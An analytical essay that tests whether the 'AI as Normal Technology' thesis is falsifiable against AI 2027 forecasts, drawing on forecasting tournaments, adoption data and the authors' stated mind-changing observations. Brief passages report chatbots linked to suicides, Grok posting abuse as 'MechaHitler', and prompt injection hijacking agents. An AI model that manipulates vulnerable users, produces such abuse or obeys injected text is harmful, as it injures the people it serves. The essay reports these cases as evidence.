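The panel would still have to decide how much weight to give each indicator, and its members' worldviews could influence that decision. If they published their weights, an outsider could at least see whether the verdict depended on one disputed choice. Getting the data is a harder problem. Cotra points out that outsiders can't test whether AI can transfer skills to unfamiliar tasks, because they don't know what it was trained on. The authors' guide accepts the general difficulty, saying that "we lack ways of resolving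 those predictions" until people get better at measuring the present. This counts against Narayanan's proposal as much as against ordinary forecasting, since both need the measurements.

### Three questions for any such view

To be testable, a broad view of the future should rule out something that is reasonably likely under a rival view. "AI's effects will be gradual" doesn't do this until someone says how much change in how short a time would count as sudden, nor does "AI will transform the economy" until someone says what an untransformed economy would look like.

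A broad view of the future is untestable when it predicts events without giving dates, because an event that has not happened can always happen later. Lakatos was willing to give a new research programme decades to prove itself. That suits astronomy, but governments must decide on AI policy much sooner, so a view that looks decades ahead needs some predictions that can be checked within a few years.

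Before the results are known, both sides should agree on who will judge them and where the data will come from. They should also agree on what happens if the data never appear, because otherwise a company could leave the question open indefinitely by keeping its records private.

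## Should a breakthrough in capability count against the view?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a large leap in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay afterwards and suspected that the disappointment had won over some of the new readers. In their guide, published in AI as Normal Technology that September, they told these readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It predicts that change will be slow even if capability keeps rising fast, because people take a long time to put AI to use. So neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to the view.

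Critics who call the view unfalsifiable have their best argument in its rule that capability results don't count for or against it. Short-timeline forecasters argue mostly from capability, so the rule excludes most of their evidence in advance. But the rule also means that some new supporters, who were won over by a disappointing result, joined for a bad reason. Someone who only wanted to protect the view would have counted that disappointment in its favor and dismissed the breakthroughs.

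Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the rule quite evenly. They describe GPT-5 as a different kind of success, because OpenAI had concentrated on making ChatGPT easier to use. The new version chose a model for the user automatically, and use of the "thinking" models rose dramatically. They read this, like OpenAI's practice of sending engineers to customers, as a sign that AI companies are accepting how much work adoption requires. But an observation can support a view only if its absence would have weakened that view. If these efforts count in favour of the view, then a release that succeeded on capability alone, with no such work, would have to count at least slightly against it.

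The automatic switching is also awkward for them because they had used the tiny share of people choosing "thinking" models as a sign of how slowly habits change, and then one software update changed which models people used.

### What is almost tautological, and what isn't

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that anyone who shares their causal account of how AI affects society already subscribes to the thesis. They write that this makes the thesis "almost tautological" in many readers' minds, and they call it "a very weak claim". They state it anyway because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, which treats AI as an exception among technologies. They explain that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

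A tautology is true whatever happens. If these two worldviews contradict each other, at least one is false, and neither is a tautology. The reason given for stating the thesis therefore implies that it could be wrong.

The opposite claim can sound just as obvious. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that an AI system able to develop its own successor could start a process that "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world". In that sentence, the transformation follows directly from the self-improvement, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would put several slow stages in between.

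Their argument is easier to judge in steps:

1. AI changes society only when people use it.
2. Using it for important work takes products, new habits, reorganised firms and often new rules.
3. The main limits on how fast this happens lie outside the AI system.
4. More capable AI does not loosen those limits much.
5. So a gain in capability does not quickly change society.

The first step is nearly a truism, since a model that nobody runs does nothing. But investors may build data centres and students may avoid some careers because of what they expect AI to do later.

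The second step is partly a truism and partly history. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's productivity benefits took decades to appear in full. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, they were still hard to find in the statistics. Much of the delay came from reorganising factories, including how owners hired, trained and managed workers. This is good evidence about electricity, but whether AI requires as much reorganisation is an empirical question.

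The second step doesn't cover every use of AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in the authors' newsletter, acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. A breakthrough in hacking could therefore do damage within weeks, even if AI were spreading slowly through offices.

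The third and fourth steps are empirical, and the fourth matters most. Without it, the limits could be outside the system today and still disappear as the system improves. The guide commits to the fourth step by saying that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion.

The conclusion can also mean either that capability is not enough by itself, which almost everyone accepts, or that large economic effects will take decades however capable AI becomes, which the short-timeline forecasters reject. A defender who argues for the first, much weaker claim and then relies on the second makes the thesis look safer than it is.

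### Which limits really lie outside the system?

Some limits on AI's impact would clearly remain after a breakthrough in capability. In his ICML keynote in July 2026, Narayanan pointed out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Part of that time is administrative, but part is biological, because nobody can find out in six months whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years. An AI system might pick better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, but it could not shorten the five years needed to observe survival.

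Other limits are less clearly external. In the same talk, Narayanan listed reliability first among the barriers that he said AI companies would not solve in the lab, followed by integration with existing systems, knowledge that professions have not written down, and regulation. But reliability is largely a property of the AI system. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This shows that accuracy can improve much faster than reliability, but not that developers are unable to improve reliability. Narayanan hopes they will, and says this would make automation easier.

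The same problem affects one of the examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests gave it information it would not have when doctors needed the prediction. The essay uses the case to explain why hospitals are right to adopt such tools slowly. But the cause was a design error, and better developers or better AI might have caught it. If better AI made such errors rare, hospitals would have less reason to wait. A breakthrough in reliability should therefore count more against the thesis than another high benchmark score.

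In some passages, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making the fourth step true by definition. *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, distinguishes capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which is the ability to change the environment. Power depends on how people design the system's surroundings. They apply this distinction to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They say such a definition describes the state of the world and nobody could test for it in a laboratory.

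Their example is a medical researcher. Whether AI can do that job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They write that "we shouldn't and we won't", so AI could not do the job, however capable it became.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, because a system with no access to patients cannot experiment on them. But if every effect on the world counts as power that people granted, capability can never produce an effect by itself, and no event could show otherwise. The claim that we won't allow such experiments is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong. Some country might allow them, or hospitals might let AI design and run trials while a doctor signs the forms. We can test the view by tracking what people permit as systems improve, and how quickly they permit it.

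### Can capable AI remove the limits?

The forecasters reject the fourth step. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to eventually produce models so capable that calculations about what AI can't do become irrelevant. It suggests that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. It grants that industry has more barriers, since someone has to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork.

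Kokotajlo goes further in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that in the future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If he is right, the slow adjustment of workers and firms would no longer limit anything important, because whoever controlled the AIs could do without them.

The guide's restatement of the thesis doesn't quite answer this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that AI cannot overcome outside limits simply by improving "its own technical design". That is true of a system that stays in the laboratory, but the forecasters are thinking of people using the improved system to design a smaller drug trial, prepare an application to a regulator or lobby a legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that these uses of better AI would not speed things up much.

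They have some support for this, because many institutions are slow for reasons other than a shortage of clever people. Plenty of competent engineers know how to modernise air traffic control, but it still hasn't happened. The guide attributes such delays to coordination problems, where many parties would have to agree to change together. Any of them could still refuse, even with better advice. But earlier technologies such as electricity and computers could not draft the new rules, write the software or negotiate with the parties, so their record is weaker evidence about a technology that might do all of these.

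The forecasters also answer that the most important adopters need not wait for everyone else. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armies among these adopters, and explains why general-purpose AI may spread more easily than the products Narayanan and Kapoor studied. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. But a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing in the treatment plan, and the hospital may never know. The project compares the doctor's use of ChatGPT to a lawyer consulting a paralegal.

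Its evidence is strongest for AI companies, which need no outside permission to use their own models for research. For government, it cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. For the armed forces, it cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. These figures show that people in government had access to AI and wanted it, but not that agencies had changed how they make decisions. A contract may also be signed years before soldiers rely on what it pays for.

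The normal-technology view has a gap around military AI, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Narayanan and Kapoor announced the exclusion at the start, so they aren't moving the target, but they could say the essay never covered armies if an army put AI in charge of major decisions within two years. The AI Futures Project objects that arms races are largely military, and that armies depend on the same companies that sell AI to civilians.

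### When is it fair to ignore capability news?

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule makes more sense once the chance of rapid social change is split into two parts:

chance of rapid change = chance that AI reaches some high level of capability × chance of rapid change if it does

"AI as Normal Technology" is about whether rapid change would follow if AI reached the high level, while a breakthrough mainly affects the chance of reaching it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of rapid change at that level is 5% on the paper's view and 60% on the forecasters' view. Suppose also that a breakthrough raises the chance of reaching the level from 20% to 50%. The overall chance of rapid change then rises from 1% to 2.5% on the paper's view, and from 12% to 30% on the forecasters'. A reader who thinks each view equally likely to be right would go from 6.5% to about 16%.

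This reader is no more sceptical of the thesis than before, as the authors advise, but now has much more reason to prepare for rapid change. Only someone already confident in the thesis can treat the breakthrough as nearly irrelevant.

The calculation assumes that both camps found the breakthrough equally likely, which is roughly true for many releases. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps said they expected AI systems to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, matching or beating human experts on them. The assumption fails where Narayanan and Kapoor made a forecast about capability itself, as they did about election forecasting and when they said in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A breakthrough in either would count against what they wrote, and they accept in a footnote to the guide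 that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

An imaginary case shows how the same rule can be fair or evasive. Suppose that in 2028 a company releases a system that handles home insurance claims better than experienced staff in every test. A defender of the normal-technology view says the release has no bearing on the thesis, and predicts that in 2031 insurers will still have a person decide at least four claims in five, because insurers are liable for errors and will need years to reorganise their departments.

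This is a fair way to ignore the release, which also improves the test. Slow automation before 2028 might only have meant that the AI was not good enough, but afterwards it would be evidence of limits outside the AI. If people decided only one claim in five by 2031, the defender would have been wrong.

Now suppose the defender gives no figure. If people still decide most claims in 2031, the defender cites liability as the reason. If AI decides most of them, the defender says that insurance was already highly digital, that the staff found other work, and that electricity also eliminated some jobs quickly, so AI is still a normal technology. Each explanation might be true. But the defender would count either result as a success, so the thesis no longer predicts anything about insurance claims.

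Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the first defender on the speed of economic change. They call sudden economic impacts implausible and say the important ones will take decades, which rules out a good deal. They are much less restrictive about the size of the change. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, criticizes an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a foreseeable future where chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The post asks how anyone can call that normal. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones. So even very large changes from AI would refute the view only if they came too fast or people lost control of them.

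Critics might still suspect that Narayanan and Kapoor will redescribe fast change as slow. The guide provides a small test of this, because in it they admit that they were wrong to dismiss as a cognitive bias the widespread feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast. They now think the feeling has a real cause. People used to get access to a new technology gradually, as prices fell, but they get new AI features immediately and constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still think actual use has sped up only slightly.

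Here the thesis stayed the same and the explanation changed, as a critic would expect. But the new explanation is better than a pure excuse, because it implies that most people who get a new feature decide not to use it, and companies could check that in their records.

Their treatment of a popular chart, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, is harder to assess. They reject the chart because two months is too short for people to change how they work, and say it would be useful if it gave evidence that the usual barriers had weakened. This standard is reasonable, but they do not say how much the barriers would have to weaken or how many months would be enough.

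### If the view is wrong, it may be wrong wholesale

Many people have looked for a position between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two can produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge", because each is a coherent account of what causes what. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

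The fourth step of their argument helps explain why. If capable AI can get past the outside limits, the forecast of gradual economic change fails in many industries at once. This also weakens their policy advice, which relies on institutions having time to observe problems and adapt. Their arguments about keeping AI under control are largely separate and might still hold, but people would have less time to act on them.

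If the thesis failed gradually, employment and productivity figures would show early signs of it. But on the forecasters' account, AI behaves much like a normal technology until it comes close to strong AGI, so those figures could keep supporting Narayanan and Kapoor's view until shortly before it failed. Capability news is weak evidence about the thesis, but it might be the only evidence that arrives early enough to act on.

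In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor do watch capability. *AGI is not a milestone* grants that recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities in AI's impact, and calls for early warning systems to detect it. The guide describes plans to build one such system from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents. They want it to detect when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They regard that level of capability as necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient. They write that reaching it will "much more acutely stress our theses" about non-technological barriers.

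This is a better rule than the one they gave readers after GPT-5. After a breakthrough in law or medicine, they could no longer explain slow change by saying that the AI wasn't good enough, though the breakthrough would not immediately refute their view.

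## Which predictions in the original essay could turn out false, and how have they fared?

Early in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Four of these are definite enough to check, but what would count as a failure depends largely on the qualifiers in each.

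| Prediction | Qualifiers | What a test would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections | AI must do so "meaningfully", and the humans may work in teams with "simple automated tools" | How big a lead is meaningful, and which tools are simple |
| AI will not outperform trained humans at persuasion | As above, and people must act against their own self-interest | How much the act must cost them |
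| AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks | Covers only tasks where errors are costly | Whether asking AI for advice counts as use |
| Transformative economic and social effects will take decades | Describes the median outcome | How large an effect is transformative |

The predictions about forecasting and persuasion rest on the same argument. Computers are far better than humans at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect most of the remaining error to be irreducible because it comes from chance, and they think trained people are already close to the limit of what skill can achieve. A large lead for AI in either task would therefore count against the argument as well as the prediction.

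### Can AI out-forecast trained humans?

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the test closest to the essay's terms. In its 2026 tournaments, ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered some of the same questions as a large field of bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. The spring round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, of which the Pros answered 99. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then combined each side's forecasts into a single team forecast.

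*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros in six rounds. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Round | Bot team's score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
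| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. The bots have caught up with the Pros, or nearly so, but have not outperformed them, so the prediction stands.

The tournament's human forecasters fit the essay's terms well, since the Pros are trained and Metaculus scores them as a team. Its questions fit less well. The spring questions covered geopolitics and elections, but also sport, cryptocurrencies and the number of cars Tesla would deliver. The bots beat the Pros on questions with a numerical answer and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the forms that most questions about elections take. Metaculus warns against relying on this difference because there were only 21 numerical questions. If the pattern is real, the bots may be further behind the Pros on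 geopolitics than they are overall.

A tournament of this size could also miss a small lead for the bots. In the spring round, the 95% confidence interval for their score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With the same spread of scores, distinguishing a two-point lead from chance would take more than 300 questions. The word "meaningfully" doesn't specify whether two points would be enough.

The results are more favourable to AI on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the small group of people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually accurate forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A few months earlier, oliviahelens had cited the institute's projection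 of parity by mid-2027, so the result came about a year ahead of that projection.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI forecasts, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal called *Not So Fast*. It objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals, and that few of the questions are about geopolitics. One of the institute's example questions is whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

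Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections matter because the essay's prediction is specifically about teams and geopolitical events. This makes ForecastBench a weaker test of the prediction than the Metaculus tournament. Good Judgment also cited that tournament as evidence of a large human lead, but that lead has since disappeared over the two rounds of 2026.

A further problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that they come from prediction platforms where a current price or consensus forecast already exists. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price ForecastBench gave them, and none beat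 it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to beating it were a system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute had reported that Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, but an entrant could have done about as well by copying the price.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone, so it must have picked up something traders had missed. Other papers report that AI has already beaten superforecasters, but they tested it on questions whose answers were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that this is risky because information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or the material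 it retrieves.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the prediction about forecasting a great test case. He admits he has thought about it longer than any other prediction in the essay without finding a decisive refutation. He reasons that if AI reaches the level of the best humans and then levels off, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about persuasion and research too. If AI goes far beyond the best humans, he argues, we should expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer should be decisive by about the middle of 2028.

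On this reasoning, the current tie is weak evidence for either camp, because both could expect AI to catch up with the best forecasters. They disagree about what happens afterwards.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says he thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they could not. He argues that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and he says such systems can do in half an hour what would take him a week. If he is right, some of the forecasting error that looked irreducible came from a lack of time for analysis. This is a reason to expect AI to gain some lead over people, though not necessarily a large one, because elections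 would still depend on events that no amount of reading reveals.

### The moving human benchmark

The AI Futures Project disputes the idea that human performance marks the limit of forecasting. It adds the unassisted superforecaster teams of 2020 to the supposed ceilings of 1980 and 2010. Better selection, teamwork or software broke the record each time. The project compares the prediction to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

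This shows that earlier records were not the limit, but not how much room for improvement is left. The project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting may be closer to its theoretical maximum than most skills are.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay contains a possible answer to the project's later objection. They count AI among the tools that make up human ability, so in their view human performance has no fixed ceiling, and every improvement in AI also improves the performance of the people it competes with.

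That makes a test very hard to fail. Suppose a team of human forecasters scores 30 points on some scale and a bot scores 40. If the team may consult the bot, it can submit the bot's forecasts unchanged and also score 40, or perhaps 41 if it catches an occasional mistake. A year later, the bot scores 60 and so does the team. The bot now scores twice what the team scored alone, but it still hasn't outperformed the team that uses it. It could do so only if the team made the bot's forecasts worse by changing them.

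Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this standard to chess. They write that a human working with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it, and they treat chess as a game in which AI far surpasses human performance. That comparison is with people playing unaided, so a critic can reasonably ask them to judge AI forecasting against unaided people too.

The wording of the forecasting prediction also helps the critic. The human team may use "simple automated tools", which would naturally include a program that averages the members' estimates. The phrase would have to be stretched to cover the AI forecaster Alexander tried, which sent out several subagents, cited 212 sources and produced a probability in five minutes for $8.

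De Neufville reports that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If some of the Metaculus Pros did this in 2026, AI tied with people who had its help, and it may already forecast better than people who work without it.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, tried to avoid the problem by fixing the human side in advance. In December 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans "working without AI assistance" at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. They named two results that would count as a yes. One was beating superforecasters who had no AI help. The other was a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened,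 so lower is better.)

Neither result had clearly appeared by the deadline. The summer tournament ended in a near-tie, and Dominus had found no AI system that beat the market prices on ForecastBench. But Ren and Khoja's phrase "most trained humans" is open to interpretation. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually in the summer, the best bot came fifth, behind four Pros and ahead of the other six, so it beat most of the Pros even though the Pros as a team beat the bots.

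For a fair test, the organizers would have to choose between these descriptions before the forecasting began. They might recruit ten superforecasters, let them discuss the questions and update their answers, allow them search engines and spreadsheets but no language models, and ask them 300 questions about geopolitics. A second group of equal skill could answer the same questions with help from the best available bot. If the bot alone beat the first group by an agreed margin, the prediction would have failed. Comparing the second group with the bot alone would show whether people still contributed anything.

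Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench shows that a fair test also needs new human forecasts in every round, though the rules for the human team should stay the same. Without new forecasts, organisers would be comparing this year's AI with people's answers from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Persuading people against their own interest

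The prediction about persuasion depends heavily on its qualifier that people must act against their own self-interest. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated this with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested whether language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they gave up nothing. In others they had to give up something small, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily.

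If an experiment found that AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the result did not meet their terms. They would not be moving the target, because they set those terms beforehand.

Such a result would still weaken the argument behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor said that trained people are close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in persuasion, and a large lead over professionals would be hard to reconcile with that. They could answer that the limit applies only where self-interest makes people resist. That is plausible, because someone about to lose their savings has more reason to be suspicious than someone giving a few pounds to charity. But it is a narrower claim than their original one about persuasion in general.

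oliviahelens argues that events had already begun to falsify the persuasion prediction, and cites two kinds of evidence. In a controlled study from 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. There have also been suicides after long conversations with chatbots. The debates had human opponents but no cost to the person who changed their mind. The deaths involved the greatest possible cost, but nobody can compare them with what a trained human would have done, and it is difficult to establish how much the chatbot contributed.

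An experiment could combine the two halves by giving each participant £20 and having an AI system or a professional salesperson try to talk them into handing it over to the persuader, with no charity involved and nothing in return. Ethics rules would keep the stakes low, so the results might not apply to serious self-harm or large frauds. The best evidence on those might come from police and banks, if they could compare how often victims pay when the fraudster is a person and when it is an AI system.

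### How fast is AI spreading in high-consequence work?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". They based this partly on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Safety was a major reason for using simple methods, because complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise.

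The AI Futures Project answers that these tools belong to the AI of the 2010s and that newer AI has bypassed them. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It also mentions reports that President Trump's tariff rates, announced in April 2025, may have come from a chatbot. The formula made little economic sense but matched the answers four popular models gave when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI. If the reports were true, AI would have influenced a hugely consequential decision in one session, without any institution adopting it.

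Whether figures like these contradict the prediction depends on what counts as diffusion. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a draft is using AI in a high-consequence profession, and a rise from 19% to 79% in a year isn't slow. But the lawyer still decides what to file, whereas the review of 50 applications concerned systems whose output directly shaped decisions about people. Wider use of chatbots for informal advice doesn't show that such systems have spread.

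Both readings are reasonable, but someone who switched between them could defend the prediction whatever happened. If most doctors consulted AI, they could say it was only giving advice. If hospitals then let AI write prescriptions, they could say diffusion was still slow because doctors had spent years getting used to it. Testing the prediction requires separate figures for people who ask AI for advice, people who usually follow its advice, and organisations that let AI act without approval. Fast growth in the last group would contradict the prediction on any fair reading.

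The project also doubts that fear of errors slows adoption much. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI put an untested update of its Grok chatbot on the social network X. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a technology company will take risks with its reputation and that users will forgive it. It is weaker evidence about hospitals and courts, where victims can sue and regulators can intervene.

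People sometimes cite employment in regulated professions in place of data on AI use. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to automation. This counts against rapid replacement, but radiologists could still be using a lot of AI, because faster readings could lead hospitals to order more scans and hire more people. The useful figure for testing the essay's prediction would be the share of scans on which AI reports without a radiologist checking the result.

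### Do jobs and economic growth look normal?

The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that the normal-technology view seemed to fit much of the evidence. Three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet perform any 2022 job from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate".

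By the likelihood-ratio test, these figures are only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over the AI Futures Project's. Kokotajlo's scenario has the wider economy looking basically the same until 2028, so average growth and low unemployment in 2026 were likely under both views. The figures are stronger evidence against predictions that mass unemployment would come sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 of an imminent "white-collar bloodbath", and an unemployment rate below 5% a year later was less likely if he was right.

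Software could test the two views sooner, because the industry has little regulation and enthusiastic users. The AI Futures Project cites a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI writes 30% of the company's code, and a claim by the maker of the coding tool Cursor that its million daily users generate almost a billion lines a day. These figures measure only code, and testing, product decisions and users' limited attention could hold back finished software even if AI multiplied the code. If much better models produce far more code but hardly any more useful programs, the limits are probably outside the AI. If the number of useful programs also rises quickly, the forecasters' case gets stronger.

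The usual adoption figures have a different weakness, because the result depends on the comparison. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that many people hardly use the AI they have, so AI may be spreading more slowly. They cite an estimate that AI use in August 2024 had raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. oliviahelens thinks social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, are fairer comparisons. The AI Futures Project rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Since each side can pick a comparison that suits it, adoption rates are poor evidence unless both agree on the measure first.

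In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (21 May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed Thompson's agreement about jobs and wrote that their account of slow diffusion had helped to explain why rapid, widespread job losses were unlikely. This is fair as a reply to Amodei but premature as a reply to *AI 2027*, because the figures do little to separate their position from that of the AI Futures Project.

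Thompson did not accept the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this could force governments to stop companies from selling products. He took the need for such measures as a sign that AI is not a normal technology. They answered that their argument about misuse never depended on slow diffusion, so economic data neither support nor weaken it.

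They call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs more justification. They argue that such controls were at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, but that AI has no similar physical bottleneck and rivals can match the leading systems within months.

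If the US government banned the release of a powerful model, both sides could claim the ban supported their view. Thompson could say that AI had proved abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the government had ignored their advice, since they wrote that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that work less well. It would be more useful to count successful attacks that used AI, and to compare places that had invested in defences with places that had not. If well-prepared hospitals and power companies suffered almost as much as unprepared ones, that would seriously weaken the case for resilience, even if AI was spreading slowly through the economy.

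## What did the authors say would change their minds, and has any of it happened?

Narayanan and Kapoor have named at least eight observations that would count against some part of their view. By December 2026, two had partly happened and none had fully happened. Six come from a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan in April 2025, the month the essay appeared. The other two come from the guide that AI as Normal Technology published that September and the joint statement with the AI 2027 camp in Asterisk that November.

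Kapoor took no part in the April conversation, so the first six commitments are Narayanan's alone. Cotra suggested four of them, and Narayanan said how far each would move him. He raised the other two himself: a real-world skill developed in the lab, and attackers gaining on defenders in cybersecurity.

| Observation | Stated | Strength of commitment | Deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
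| A general personal assistant works out of the box | April 2025 | "Definitely be a big shift" | End of 2026 | Unmet |
| An agent is reliable, but too slow and costly to sell | April 2025 | "Super convincing" | None | Unmet |
| Developers build a real-world skill mostly in the lab | April 2025 | The "most convincing" kind of experiment | None | Too vague to judge |
| Skills transfer from games or simulations to open-ended tasks | April 2025 | "Very much a point against" the speed limit | None | Too vague to judge |
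| AI companies defer broadly to their own systems | April 2025 | "Really strong evidence" | None | Partly met |
| Attackers gain on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves | April 2025 | Would show that slowing AI may be right | None | Too vague to judge |
| Someone achieves recursive self-improvement | September 2025 | "More likely that we're wrong" | None | Partly met |
| Someone develops and deploys strong AGI | November 2025 | The view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" | About November 2035 | Unmet |

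### Assistants that work out of the box

Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general assistant could send emails and book flights without special preparation, and did it well enough that he would want to use it. He said this would significantly change his view of how quickly AI will affect the world. He recalled that when OpenAI released GPT-4, everyone expected such assistants within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, confusion about context, and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in an email takes control of the agent reading it.

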